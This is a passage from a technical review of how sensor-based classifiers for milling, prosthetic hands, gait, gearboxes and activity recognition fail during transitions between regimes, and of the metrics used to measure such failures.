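The alternative that Wang and colleagues built starts from the idea that a steady-state classifier's scores may be informative during a transition even when its output is wrong. As the cutter enters the metal, the score for "no interaction" should fall while the score for "entry" rises. A series of windows also shows the direction of the change, which a single window cannot. (Physicists have used classifier outputs in a similar way to locate changes of phase.)

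A convolutional network, here called the window network, converts each window into four scores, one per state. The system does this for eight successive windows, reducing 3,200 readings to 32 scores. A much smaller sequence network then uses these scores to choose among seven classes: the four states and three transition events, one for each change between neighbouring states. It classifies only the most recent of the eight windows.

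Wang and colleagues first trained the window network on 2,936 windows from well-defined steady regions, because it is much larger than the other network, with about 507,000 adjustable numbers compared with 9,300. They then trained both networks together on 3,576 eight-window sequences, which included transitions. This joint training also adjusted the window network, so in the finished system it was no longer a steady-state classifier. They did not test whether the scores of an unaltered steady-state classifier would have been enough.

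It is unclear how much signal the eight windows cover. Wang and colleagues write that neighbouring windows overlap by 25 readings, which would mean that each window starts 375 readings after the previous one and that eight windows span 12.1 seconds. If each window instead starts 25 readings after the previous one, eight windows span 2.3 seconds. The shorter span is much more plausible. In the sample cut that *A Survey on Proactive Customer Care* describes, stable cutting begins after ten seconds, so a system that needed 12.1 seconds of signal would produce its first output after the entry was over. Its decisions would also come 1.5 seconds apart, which is hard to reconcile with the delays below, several of which are within a tenth of a second of each other. The calculations that follow therefore assume that windows start 25 readings, or 0.1 seconds, apart.

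The last component is a finite state machine, in which experts on the milling machine list the possible states and the changes allowed between them. The version for this study allows seven changes, three of which occur in the recordings. The state machine tracks the current state and accepts a new one only if the networks output a transition event that leads from the current state to the new one. If the current state is constant milling and the networks output "entry", the state machine rejects the change and records the incident. The design also includes adding these incidents to the training data and retraining the networks after a period of use.

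This rule can also block a genuine change, because the state machine changes state only when the networks detect the corresponding event. If they miss the passage from entry to constant milling, the state machine stays in "entry" while the cutter is already at full width. Overlapping windows give the networks several chances to detect each event, and Wang and colleagues report no case of the state machine getting stuck this way. The approach also suits milling better than it suits a prosthetic hand, whose user may go from any grip to any other, leaving few changes to rule out as impossible.

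### Scores on separate sequences

Wang and colleagues tested the two networks, without the state machine, on 894 sequences. Precision (*P*) is the share of sequences assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall (*R*) is the share of sequences belonging to a class that the networks classify correctly. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
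|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Entry | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| Constant milling | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Exit | 0.919 | 0.971 | 0.944 |
| No interaction → entry | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.966 |
| Entry → constant milling | 0.896 | 0.796 | 0.843 |
| Constant milling → exit | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.925 |

The average F1 is 0.973 for the states and 0.911 for the transitions. Most of that gap comes from the transition from entry to constant milling, where the networks missed about one example in five. Wang and colleagues think this change is so gradual that the fixed stretch of signal doesn't contain enough data to capture it. But part of the difficulty may be that signals near the end of entry have no single right label.

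All of these scores may be too high. The test set is exactly a fifth of the 4,470 sequences used in joint training and testing, which looks like a random split of one pool, although Wang and colleagues don't state whether test and training sequences came from separate cuts. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the share of data common to successive windows as (*L* − *s*)/*L*, where *L* is the window length and *s* is the step. Here *L* is 400 and *s* is 25, so successive windows share 94% of their data, and a random split would put near-copies of many test windows into the training set. In that paper's experiments, which used windows of 700 readings, raising the step from 2 to 100 lowered the precision measured on random splits by a median of 0.256, partly because fewer near-copies remained and partly because the training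 set shrank.

The 894 sequences overlap, so they are not separate trials of the system. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) makes the general point that neighbouring windows reuse the same readings and tend to repeat the same errors. The number of distinct cuts in the test set would better indicate how far the scores can be trusted.

### Delays in five simulated runs

Wang and colleagues also played back recordings of five complete cuts as if the data were arriving live. With the state machine, the system identified the right sequence of states in all five, with brief misclassifications in only one segment. They then compared the time of each detected change with a transition point they had marked by hand. The table gives the delays in seconds. A negative value means the system switched before the marked point, and the averages in the last column ignore the sign.

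| Transition and system | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction → entry, two networks | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.136 | 0.088 | 0.140 | 0.14 |
| No interaction → entry, baseline | 0.356 | 0.360 | 0.448 | 0.396 | 0.448 | 0.40 |
| Entry → constant, two networks | −0.700 | 0.820 | 0.380 | 0.036 | 0.324 | 0.45 |
| Entry → constant, baseline | 0.116 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.408 | 0.260 | 0.37 |
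| Constant → exit, two networks | 0.160 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.17 |
| Constant → exit, baseline | 0.552 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.456 | 0.432 | 0.47 |

Over all 15 changes the average is 0.25 seconds for the two-network system and 0.42 for the baseline. (Wang and colleagues give 0.24 for their own system, which the table doesn't quite reproduce. Counting the early detection as negative gives 0.16.)

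The overall average combines different results for sharp and gradual transitions. At the two sharp transitions, the two-network system was faster than the baseline in all ten comparisons, by 0.28 seconds on average. At the gradual one, the baseline was closer to the marked point in three of five cuts and more consistent, with delays that spanned about half a second, compared with one and a half seconds for the two-network system. So the system trained on transitions has no demonstrated timing advantage at the gradual transition, where timing is hardest.

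Five cuts are a small sample. If two systems were equally fast, one of them would still win all five comparisons at a given transition one time in sixteen. Wang and colleagues also don't state whether they used windows from these five cuts in training.

The hand-marked points are also uncertain. For *MM-CleanJerk* (2026), a dataset of weightlifting recordings, three people independently marked the phases of 246 lifts on video. The standard deviation of their marks was typically 69 milliseconds. It fell to 51 milliseconds for the sharp pulls, and agreement was lowest for gradual changes into rest. If marks on a current trace vary by a similar amount, the 0.28-second gap at the sharp transitions is probably real, but the baseline's 0.08-second lead at the gradual one could easily come from the placement of the marks. A misplaced mark can change which system looks more accurate, but not which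 switched first, because both are measured against the same point.

Wang and colleagues inferred the baseline's change points by hand from its outputs and ignored the brief misclassifications that followed, which favours the baseline. A controller acting on the baseline's raw decisions would have had to either wait longer for a stable answer than the table implies or react to wrong answers.

Window length may account for some of the baseline's delay. At the sharp transitions, the baseline switched after 0.44 seconds on average, when a little over a quarter of its 1.6-second window came from the new state. If it switched at the same fraction of a 0.8-second window, its delay would fall to about 0.22 seconds, close to the two-network system's 0.15 seconds, though shorter windows might make it less accurate within the states. The two-network system switched when about a tenth of its latest window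 was new. Its speed could be due to its training examples of such windows, which were labelled as transition events, or to the seven earlier windows it could compare with the latest one.

Two more runs would have helped to separate these explanations. Both would give a single network the whole 2.3 seconds of signal, but one would train it on only the four states and the other on all seven classes. If only the seven-class version were fast, the transition examples would explain the speed, and if both were fast, the longer stretch of signal would explain it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single-stage network could do as well as their two-stage design, which they prefer because it is easier to train and more efficient in real time.

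## How can reliability around transitions be measured in a running system?

Suppose a classifier is right 98% of the time within regimes and 50% of the time during transitions, and transitions make up 5% of the stream. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%. A classifier that is right 95.6% of the time everywhere gets the same score, although the two would feel very different to someone using them to control a prosthetic hand. Overall accuracy also gives developers little reason to work on transitions, because raising accuracy there from 50% to 80% adds only 1.5 percentage points, about as much as raising accuracy within regimes from 98% to 99.6%.

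The simplest remedy is to score transitions separately. *RevalExo* (Lamsal, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) did this for the recognition of eleven kinds of movement, including walking, stair climbing and sitting down, using leg-worn motion sensors and, for some participants, a head-mounted camera. The 27 participants were older adults and stroke survivors, groups that might use a powered exoskeleton. F1 was about 93% overall but about 68% for predictions within 0.25 seconds of a change in movement. The paper describes transitions as rare in training data, so this gap does not measure the effect of leaving them out entirely.

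*Tread* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for a system that recognises level ground and stairs. Accuracy was 96.3% overall and between 92.1% and 93.6% within 0.2 seconds of a change of terrain. The two results are hard to compare because *Tread* has three classes instead of eleven, reports accuracy instead of F1, and uses a camera that can capture a staircase before the walker reaches it.

Measured transition accuracy also depends on the width of the band around each change. A classifier that is wrong for exactly 160 milliseconds after every change and right otherwise would score 60% with a band of 0.2 seconds on either side, 68% with 0.25 and 84% with 0.5. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) uses the widest of these bands, so its transition scores would be higher than those of the other two studies even if all three systems behaved identically.

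### Lining up the changes

A single score for all transitional windows doesn't show when errors start to rise or how long the rise lasts. One can find both by aligning many recorded transitions at time zero and averaging the error rate at each moment before and after. If errors rise at zero and disappear after one window length, mixed windows are a likely cause. A rise before zero may mean that the labels are late, for instance because the muscles acted before the joint moved.

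The same method works for confidence and for entropy, which measures how widely a classifier spreads its probability across the classes:

entropy(*x*) = −∑ *p*(*c* | *x*) log₂ *p*(*c* | *x*)

The sum runs over all classes *c*. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, 1 bit when two classes have half each, and about 2.8 bits when seven classes share it equally. Both quantities require only the time of the change, not a correct label for each window, so they are useful when the labels are in doubt.

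However, averaging across transitions can hide a sharp drop in confidence. If confidence falls from 100% to 50% for 50 milliseconds in every transition, but at a random point within half a second, the average curve dips only to 95%. Confident errors don't show up in the confidence curve at all. If a classifier outputs "grip" with 99% probability in half of the transitions and "open hand" with 99% in the other half, the average entropy is only 0.08 bits, even though half of the outputs contradict the other half at any given moment. The error curve should therefore be plotted alongside the confidence curve.

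### Delay, flicker and wrong classes

Raghu and colleagues, who first published their study in January 2022, proposed six measures for the transition itself. Three of them are times:

- Offset delay is the time from the prompt until the classifier leaves the old class.
- Onset delay is the time from the prompt until it settles on the new class.
- Transition duration is the time between leaving the old class and settling on the new one.

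None of the three measures captures what the classifier outputs in the meantime. The two delays also include the participant's reaction time, so they overestimate the classifier's own delay, but they are still useful for comparing classifiers on the same recordings.

Some delay comes from a system's design. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* describes a system that withdraws assistance when the wearer makes a movement outside its training data. In tests, it did so an average of 0.33 seconds after the change. About 0.25 seconds of that delay would remain even with a better classifier, because the system takes the median of its latest half-second of outputs, and a median changes only once more than half of its inputs have changed.

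The other three measures are shares of the decisions made during the transition. The first is the share of third-class errors. The second, instability, is how often two consecutive active-class decisions differ. The third is the share of "no movement" decisions, which are the safe default because a prosthetic hand that does nothing is usually better than one that makes the wrong movement.

Each of these shares has a limitation. Instability counts only active classes, so it is zero for a hand that flickers between grip and rest. Third-class error leaves out flicker between the old and new regimes. A high share of "no movement" may mean either that the classifier is cautious or that the user really did relax between two grips. All three shares mean little without the delays, because a classifier that always outputs "no movement" would score perfectly on them.

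### Six classifiers with nearly the same offline error

Raghu and colleagues applied these measures to recordings from ten participants. Each went through all 42 transitions three times, which gave 1,260 prompted changes and 63 minutes of test data. The participants didn't know which class would come next and got no feedback on the classifier's output.

They compared six common classifiers. LDA assumes all classes have the same spread, while quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) estimates a separate spread for each class. K-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the five most similar training windows, and a random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The other two were a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes, and a small neural network.

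On held-out training recordings, the six classifiers had error rates of 12.7% to 15.8%, with no statistically significant differences. The table lists these offline errors alongside the results for changes directly from one active class to another. The last column is the average duration multiplied by the average share of third-class errors, a rough estimate of how long the hand would make an unintended movement at each change.

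| Classifier | Offline error | Third-class error | Instability | "No movement" | Duration (ms) | Third-class time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 14.1% | 19.9% | 5.0% | 42.1% | 405 | 80 |
| Support vector machine | 14.5% | 32.2% | 7.4% | 19.7% | 340 | 109 |
| Neural network | 15.1% | 32.6% | 7.9% | 18.9% | 332 | 108 |
| Random forest | 12.7% | 33.3% | 9.6% | 18.0% | 336 | 112 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 15.8% | 35.9% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 326 | 117 |
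| QDA | 14.1% | 39.1% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 337 | 132 |

LDA and QDA have the same offline error, but QDA made about twice as large a share of third-class errors. The difference in time is smaller, 132 milliseconds for QDA and 80 for LDA, because LDA's transitions lasted significantly longer than those of all the other classifiers. LDA spent much of the extra time on "no movement", so whether it is the better classifier depends on how much a user minds a pause compared with a wrong movement.

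Raghu and colleagues suggest that LDA generalises better because it is simpler, and that QDA may fit its training data too closely. They also attribute LDA's behaviour around rest to its shared spread. Signals from a relaxed arm vary much less than those from an active one, so the shared spread is too wide for the rest class and enlarges the region that LDA assigns to it. LDA took 508 milliseconds to leave rest, compared with 442 to 451 milliseconds for the other classifiers. It took only 230 milliseconds to settle into rest, compared with 437 to 649 for the others.

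The kind of transition also mattered. Changes from rest to an active class were the easiest, with third-class errors between 7% and 21%. On the return to rest, the share of third-class errors was 16% for LDA and 42% to 56% for the other classifiers. Raghu and colleagues' figures show that returns to rest did worse on this measure than changes between active classes for every classifier except LDA, although they write the opposite in their discussion. Returns to rest may have done worse partly because five of the seven classes count as a third class on a return to rest, while only four do in a change between two active classes.

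Averages over a whole group hide further differences. Third-class error was twice as high for changes to one direction of wrist rotation as for changes to the other, and changes to the chuck grip were five times faster than changes to wrist extension. Anyone whose device depends on a few transitions should look at those separately.

Offline error correlated moderately with all three measures of steady-state performance (*R* = 0.54 to 0.58). Of its 18 correlations with transition measures, only three were significant. Two were for changes from rest to an active class: third-class error (0.55) and "no movement" (0.46). The third, for instability in changes between active classes, was weak (0.26). This pattern makes sense because changes from rest were the only transitions in the offline recordings. Offline error seems informative about the transitions included in the offline data.

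The weak correlations don't rule out a relationship. If each is based on 60 pairs (ten participants and six classifiers), the correlation of 0.22 for third-class errors between active classes has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.45, even if we generously treat the pairs as independent.

The training data included ramps, so the results for leaving rest are probably better than a strict steady-state classifier would achieve.

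The other concerns where a transition begins and ends. Raghu and colleagues smoothed each classifier's decisions with a nine-decision majority vote. After a prompt, the steady state began when the smoothed decision first matched the prompted class, and it ended when the smoothed decision first stopped matching that class after the next prompt. They moved these boundaries back by four decisions to compensate for the smoothing. Because each classifier's output determined which windows counted as its transitions, the six shares in each column of the table refer to six different sets of windows.

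This rule can also mistake an ordinary error for the start of a transition. If a classifier is already wrong when the prompt changes, the rule ends its steady state immediately. This may have happened in the study. The average offset delay was 151 to 221 milliseconds when participants switched between active classes, but 442 to 508 milliseconds when they left rest, although the prompts were of the same kind. People may drop a contraction faster than they start one, but 151 milliseconds is very quick for seeing a picture and reacting to it, and the standard deviations of the shorter delays were larger than the averages. In the rare cases where a classifier never output the prompted class, Raghu and colleagues assumed that the participant had made the wrong movement and discarded the contraction, which could remove some of a classifier's worst failures.

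It is also unclear whether these measures predict how well someone can use a device, a question Raghu and colleagues left to later work. Hariri and colleagues tested the older measure, offline accuracy, with sixteen participants who controlled a device live. They found that it did not predict how many tasks participants completed. The rank correlation across nine controllers was −0.27, where zero means no relationship. Nine controllers are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, and transitions are only one possible reason for the mismatch.

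### Equal accuracy, unequal stability

Betthauser and colleagues avoided the problem of self-defined transitions by using a sensor glove and two motion sensors to determine both the labels and the transitions. Each classifier made a decision every 25 milliseconds, for a total of 7,200 in the three-minute test.

Because accuracy also penalises clean but slightly late switches, they added a stability index:

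*S* = 1 − |*c*ₚ − *c*ₜ| / (*N* − 1)

Here *c*ₚ is the number of times the classifier's output switches class, *c*ₜ is the number of times the correct label switches, and *N* is the number of decisions. A classifier that switches exactly as often as the labels do gets a score of 1.

They used the index to compare two neural networks that take recent history into account. A temporal convolutional network applies learned filters to a stretch of past signal, here 1.675 seconds, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries an internal memory from one step to the next. The two had similar accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. But the convolutional network was significantly more stable than every other classifier tested, both within regimes and during transitions, while the LSTM was among the least stable.

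The index can stay close to 1 even when spurious switches are frequent. With 100 of them in 7,200 decisions over three minutes, *S* is 1 − 100/7,199 = 0.986, although the classifier makes an unintended switch every 1.8 seconds on average. Suppose the correct label changed 60 times in those three minutes. A classifier that never switched would score 0.992, higher than one that followed every change and added 100 spurious switches. A classifier that missed 50 real changes and made 50 false ones would score 1, because the index compares totals and ignores when the switches happen. The score also depends on the decision rate, so the same 100 spurious switches over three minutes would give 0.991 with one decision every 16 milliseconds.

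The number of excess switches per real change would be easier to interpret. In the example with 60 changes, the erratic classifier makes 1.7 excess switches per real change. Missed changes need a separate count so that they don't cancel out false ones.

### Scoring whole events

Another approach is to score stretches of activity instead of single decisions. *Performance metrics for activity recognition* (Ward, Lukowicz and Gellersen, 2011) argues that standard measures fail to capture three common faults in continuous recognition: a classifier may break one activity into pieces, join several into one, or get the start or end time wrong. The paper's scheme also counts insertions (detected activities that never happened) and deletions (real activities the classifier missed).

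Ward (2005), in *A categorisation of performance errors in continuous context recognition*, puts timing errors in separate categories, called underfill when the output covers too little of the real activity and overfill when it extends too far. An activity can receive a timing score in addition to its other score. The software package ward-metrics also separates errors at the start from errors at the end. For example, if a patient walks for a minute and the output reads "walking" from second 2 to 30 and from second 31 to 60, the walk is fragmented and has two seconds of start underfill.

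The scheme compares one class with all the others, so a single late switch from sitting to walking appears twice, as end overfill for sitting and start underfill for walking. If the classifier briefly outputs "stairs" between the two, that counts as an insertion for stairs. The scores record these errors separately, so someone has to combine them to see that a third class appeared wrongly at a transition.

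Chavelli, Boniol and Thomazo (2025), in *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation*, consider all classes at once and sort each unbroken run of identical wrong outputs into one of four types. The benchmark *TSB-SEG* (2026) uses the same types. In a delay error, the program puts a boundary a little too soon or too late, and in a transition error it inserts a false state where one real segment gives way to the next. An isolation error is a short wrong stretch in the middle of a segment, and a missing error means that the program overlooked a whole segment. A third-class error between two regimes roughly corresponds to the transition type.

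Chavelli and colleagues want errors near a boundary to count for less because real changes are often gradual and annotators place the boundary somewhat arbitrarily. One of their measures gives each reading a weight of 1 + 0.1*d, where *d* is its distance from the nearest true change, so an error 100 readings away weighs eleven times as much as one right at the change. This weighting is sensible for judging how well a program has divided up a recording after the fact. For a steady-state classifier that drives a motor, it would discount the errors near transitions, even though a motorized hand that opens by mistake will drop a cup whether or not it is near a boundary.

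*ReactEMG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a very strict score for muscle-signal classifiers, called transition accuracy. A one-second buffer surrounds each labelled change. Within it, the classifier must output the new class at least once and nothing other than the old and new classes. From the end of the buffer until the next one begins, every output must be the new class. If any output breaks these rules, the whole change counts as failed. *ReactEMG Stroke* (2026) uses the same kind of score for stroke patients, to detect both late switching and flicker.

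The results are much lower than ordinary accuracy. On recordings of people opening, closing and relaxing a hand, the best model labelled 89% of moments correctly but got 52% of changes right. A temporal convolutional network similar to the one that Betthauser and colleagues used scored 86% and 41% on the same measures.

However, much of that drop could come from errors during the held gestures. Participants held each gesture for five seconds, four of them outside the buffers, and the models updated their output ten times a second, giving 40 outputs per hold. If each output has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, all 40 are correct only 45% of the time, even if the classifier handles every transition perfectly. Real errors cluster, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but it did appear in one version of the model, which was trained only on public recordings of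 short gestures. That version labelled 61% of moments correctly but got 1% to 2% of changes right, because it recognised the start of a gesture and then went back to outputting "rest". The score would be more useful if researchers reported results for the buffer and the holding period separately.

A transition score can also fail to measure delay. In *Predicting Continuous Locomotion Modes via Multidimensional Feature Learning from sEMG*, Fu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) predicted changes, such as from walking to stairs, before the foot landed. They scored transitions against a reference that switches once the classifier has settled, which they defined as its fifth correct prediction, so a classifier that switches late but cleanly is not penalised. With labels set 250 milliseconds ahead, transition accuracy was 94%. The paper also reports that the system recognised about 14% of changes only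 after they had happened, which is the figure an exoskeleton designer would need.

### Separating unfamiliarity, ambiguity and delay

A prosthesis in daily use has no glove to supply correct labels. Its log can still show how often the output switches, how often it falls back to rest, and how many classes last an implausibly short time, such as a 48-millisecond grip. These counts can reveal a problem but not its cause. Finding the cause requires occasional test sessions with extra sensors, which roughly follow these steps.

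The time of each change should come from a source other than the classifier being tested. Betthauser and colleagues used a glove, Fu and colleagues used pressure sensors under the foot, and Lamsal and colleagues had annotators work from four external cameras, using written criteria such as the moment the toe leaves the ground. For a gradual change, marking both the start and the end is better than choosing a single point.

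**Scoring needs a tolerance band around each transition, set in advance.** Its width should reflect how much independent annotators or sensors disagree, plus the duration of the change if it is gradual. Inside the band, both the old and the new class count as correct, which removes errors that arise only because the labels need an exact boundary. A third class still counts as an error, and excess switches are counted separately. The band needs a fixed duration, whereas some segmentation studies set it to 1% of the recording's length, which would be 36 seconds for an hour of data. *TSB-SEG* points out that when a recording has few changes, moving a boundary by one reading can flip a score from 1 to 0, so the analysis is worth repeating with several widths.

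Mixed windows, which contain data from both sides of a change, can be identified from their timestamps and scored separately. Suppose an abrupt change occurs at time zero, the windows are 160 milliseconds long and advance in 16-millisecond steps, and the scoring uses a band of 50 milliseconds on either side of the change. The classifier outputs the old class up to 80 milliseconds, then a third class up to 144, then the new class. By ordinary accuracy, this is nine errors, all from mixed windows. Three are inside the band and could be due to the label. Of the other six, two are old-class outputs caused by delay and four are third-class outputs. If the third class lasted until 240 milliseconds, there would be six further errors, which mixing could not explain because their windows were recorded entirely after the change.

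Timing errors can be separated from other errors by shifting the classifier's output in time, separately for each change, until it best fits the labels. The errors that disappear are due to timing. The size of the shift can then be compared with the unavoidable delay from the window length and any smoothing.

To test whether a classifier fails on transitions because they are unfamiliar, one can join steady recordings from two regimes at a known moment. Windows that span the join mix the two regimes, but they contain no gradual movement, and the time of the change is certain. If the classifier does well on these windows and badly on real transitions, the gradual movement is the more likely problem. If it does badly on both, mixing alone is enough to cause errors. The join may add an artificial jump, so a control that joins two pieces from the same regime is needed. Comparing each real transitional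 window with the training data gives further evidence of unfamiliarity, but a window that happens to resemble a third class will look familiar.

Neighbouring windows are not independent tests, so it is best to average the results within each transition and then within each person. It is also best to report each direction of change separately where there are enough repetitions.

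## Where else has the failure been observed, and what does it cost?

The milling study described errors near the changes of state but did not count them. Studies of arm postures, gearboxes, walking and everyday activities report some numbers, but many of these studies included transitions in the training data, so they can't measure the effect of leaving transitions out.

### An arm strap trained only on held postures

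Xiao and Menon (2014), in *Towards the development of a wearable feedback system*, describe a forearm strap with eight force sensors that register how the muscles bulge as they contract. They wanted to track patients through the steps of drinking from a cup, a common rehabilitation exercise. The classifier's six classes were a relaxed arm, an elbow bent to 90 degrees, stretched fingers, a soft grasp, an elbow bent to 120 degrees, and a turned wrist.

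Six healthy men went through the set of postures three times, holding each for seven seconds. The program recorded five of those seconds, so the training data contained no transitions. In the test, the men changed posture when instructed, usually every three seconds, while the classifier made ten decisions a second.

Accuracy averaged 92.3% and ranged from 87.5% to 95.9%. Xiao and Menon calculated it after shifting each man's outputs by his average reaction time, which was between 0.77 and 1.33 seconds, so it excludes most of the delay. If all the remaining errors occurred at the changes, they would total about 0.23 seconds per change. The program averaged the signal over 0.2-second windows, so the windows that mix signal from before and after a change alone last almost that long.

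Xiao and Menon examined the errors closely for only one participant, the man with the lowest accuracy. Most of his errors were transitional inputs that the classifier labelled as the 90-degree elbow posture, and only about half of his 90-degree outputs were correct. Xiao and Menon blame the training procedure, which used no data from transitions. The 90-degree posture was also the least reliable output for three of the other five men, but they don't report whether those errors also occurred during transitions.

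Many of the errors went to one class, the 90-degree posture. A leftover delay would produce the old posture or the new one, so it can't explain a 90-degree output between two other postures, which would be a third-class error. In some cases that output might be reasonable. The elbow is already bent when the fingers go from stretched to grasping, and the hand may briefly relax in between, leaving the elbow bent and the hand idle, as in the 90-degree posture. The force readings alone can't show whether the arm passed through that posture or only produced similar readings.

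### A gearbox that changes speed

In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the classes were gearbox faults and the transitions were changes in speed or load. A broken tooth stays broken while the motor slows down, so the correct label is clear throughout, and ambiguous labels can't explain a wrong output.

The training data covered two steady conditions, with about ten seconds of vibration recordings in each from the healthy gearbox and from each of three faults. The test stream went from the first condition to the second and back, and the fault appeared during the second condition.

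Han and colleagues compared two systems that share a first stage, a neural network meant to extract signs of a fault that don't depend on the operating condition. The end-to-end system trains this network together with its classifier. The two-stage system keeps the trained network fixed and trains a new, simpler classifier on its outputs. When the speed changed between 2,000 and 1,500 turns a minute, the end-to-end system averaged 80% accuracy on the broken tooth, while the two-stage system averaged 95%. When the load changed between 20 and 15 newton-metres, both reached 100%.

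Speed matters more than load because it shifts the vibration's frequencies, while load mainly changes its strength. As the shaft slows from 2,000 to 1,500 turns a minute (about 33 to 25 a second), it passes through every speed in between, but the training data contain only the two end points.

The 80% is a cumulative accuracy, a running average over the whole stream, not the accuracy during transitions. The windows were 80 milliseconds long and advanced in steps of 5 milliseconds, so an instantaneous change of speed would produce only 16 windows that mix the two speeds. The fault appeared after almost 5,000 windows. An accuracy of 80% over a stream that long would mean about a thousand errors or more, and the mixed windows from two such changes could account for only 32 of them. The rest must have come from a slow change of speed, from the steady conditions, or from both.

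Han and colleagues suspect that the end-to-end system learned features specific to the conditions in its training set. Both systems had the same gap in their training data, so the gap alone doesn't determine how large the failure is. The choice of classifier made a large difference when the speed changed but none when the load changed.

### Walking on stairs and ramps

A powered leg prosthesis has to behave differently on level ground, ramps and stairs, so it needs to recognise the wearer's walking mode. Most studies in this field include transitions in the training data, but transitions usually remain harder to classify than steady walking.

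The gap between steady-state and transition accuracy varies a lot. Fu and colleagues tested eight able-bodied walkers and counted the half-second before each change of mode as the transition. A standard convolutional network was 91.1% accurate in steady walking and 88.0% in transitions, while the gap for their own network was only 1.6 percentage points. Two earlier studies that they list for comparison had gaps of 2.9 and 6.8 points. *IMU-based Real-Time Crutch Gait Phase and Step Detections in Lower-Limb Exoskeletons* (2026) reports that its model consistently performed poorly on the change from standing to walking, although the training set contained labelled examples of it.

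Lamsal and colleagues found a much larger gap when their system used motion sensors without a camera. F1 was 81% overall and 53% near transitions. They also trained this system on the seven older adults without mobility problems and tested it on the other twenty participants. F1 fell to 58% overall and 35% near transitions for ten stroke survivors, and to 40% and 22% for ten older adults with weak muscles. An unfamiliar way of walking therefore lowered F1 substantially within regimes too, so a patient's low score near transitions may have little to do with the transitions themselves.

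Live tests with prosthesis users are rarer. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* (Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan, 2025) tested five people whose prosthetic leg attaches to an implant in the thigh bone. The classifier used muscle signals, motion sensors and a pressure sensor under the heel, and its training data included transitions. Its average error was 11.6%, ranging from 1.2% to 23% across participants. The study scored live decisions only around transitions, so there is no comparable error rate for steady walking.

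They also measured when the classifier recognised each change, relative to the moment when the leg should ideally switch. The table gives the average times in seconds. A negative value means that the classifier recognised the change before that moment.

| Terrain | Stepping onto it from level ground | Returning to level ground |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, going up | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Ramp, going down | 0.94 | 0.07 |
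| Stairs, going up | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Stairs, going down | 0.79 | −0.27 |

The classifier recognised every kind of step onto a ramp or staircase at least about 0.8 seconds late. Part of the delay comes from the system's design, which allows decisions only when the heel lands or the toe leaves the ground. Ahkami and colleagues estimate that this can delay recognition by up to half a stride.

The system in *A Locomotion Intent Prediction System Based on Multi-Sensor Fusion* was about 99.5% accurate or better in steady walking. But when the leg with the sensors went first, the system could not reliably detect changes between level ground and a downward ramp before the critical moment.

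### Sitting down, standing up, and who decides when

Phones and watches that recognise everyday activities encounter transitions whenever someone sits down or gets up. Reyes Ortiz, Oneto and colleagues (2014), in *Human Activity Recognition on Smartphones with Awareness of Basic Activities*, report that a phone-based system became more accurate once it handled these movements properly, because its output fluctuated less. It also outperformed an earlier system that ignored them. However, the new system also filtered its class probabilities over time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling transitions.

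In *Transition-Aware Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2016), Reyes Ortiz, Oneto and Anguita later tried both learning transitions directly and treating them as unknown activities. They tested the approach on data with up to 33 activities.

Giving the transition its own class doesn't necessarily make it easy to recognise. *Combining Accelerometer and Gyroscope Data in Smartphone-Based Activity Recognition using Movelets* (2021) did this for sitting down and standing up, using short pieces of signal called movelets. With both sensors, accuracy for four participants was between 89.0% and 96.5% while they sat or stood, but only 80.5%, 60.0%, 45.0% and 35.0% for the movements in between. Some of these errors may occur because the movement is so brief that a piece of signal can already include the activity that follows, which the method then labels slightly too early.

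Other errors come from mistakes in labelling the data. *Beyond Confusion* (2024) examines a widely used dataset in which one participant goes from standing to ironing. The classifier appeared to fail during the change, but the recording shows clear movement, probably the person getting ready to iron, in a stretch still labelled "standing". The annotators usually marked a short stretch between two activities as "none of these", but did not do so here.

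Lamsal and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement by having three annotators independently label about a tenth of their walking recordings. Agreement was high overall, at 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was lowest for standing up (0.87) and sitting down (0.83), the two shortest classes. The annotators' boundaries typically differed by 67 milliseconds at the start of an activity and 100 at the end.

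We can use these figures to estimate how much of the transition error could come from the labels. A difference of 67 to 100 milliseconds covers 13% to 20% of the half-second band in which Lamsal and colleagues scored each transition. A program that copied one annotator perfectly would therefore lose 13 to 20 percentage points of accuracy at a typical boundary if it were scored against another annotator's labels. It would lose more at the roughly 13% of boundaries that had no counterpart within 250 milliseconds. The best model's F1 was 32 points short of perfect. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so the comparison is rough. Labels could plausibly account for half or more of the shortfall, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

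Ahkami and colleagues also suspected that their labels were inaccurate, because a person had marked each transition by pressing a key. When they widened the scoring period around the marks, errors fell for all participants, and they concluded that misplaced marks had caused some of the errors. They may be right, but a wider period would also lower the error of a classifier that switches late.

Sleep-stage labels have a similar uncertainty. Scorers divide the night into 30-second epochs and give each epoch a single stage. If the sleeper changes stage within an epoch, scorers assign the stage that fills most of it, so a recorded boundary can be up to 15 seconds from the real one. A program that located every change to the second would still disagree with the recorded boundaries. Unless developers remove the mixed epochs, a sleep classifier also trains on them, with labels that describe only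 the larger part of each.

### When the regime itself is new

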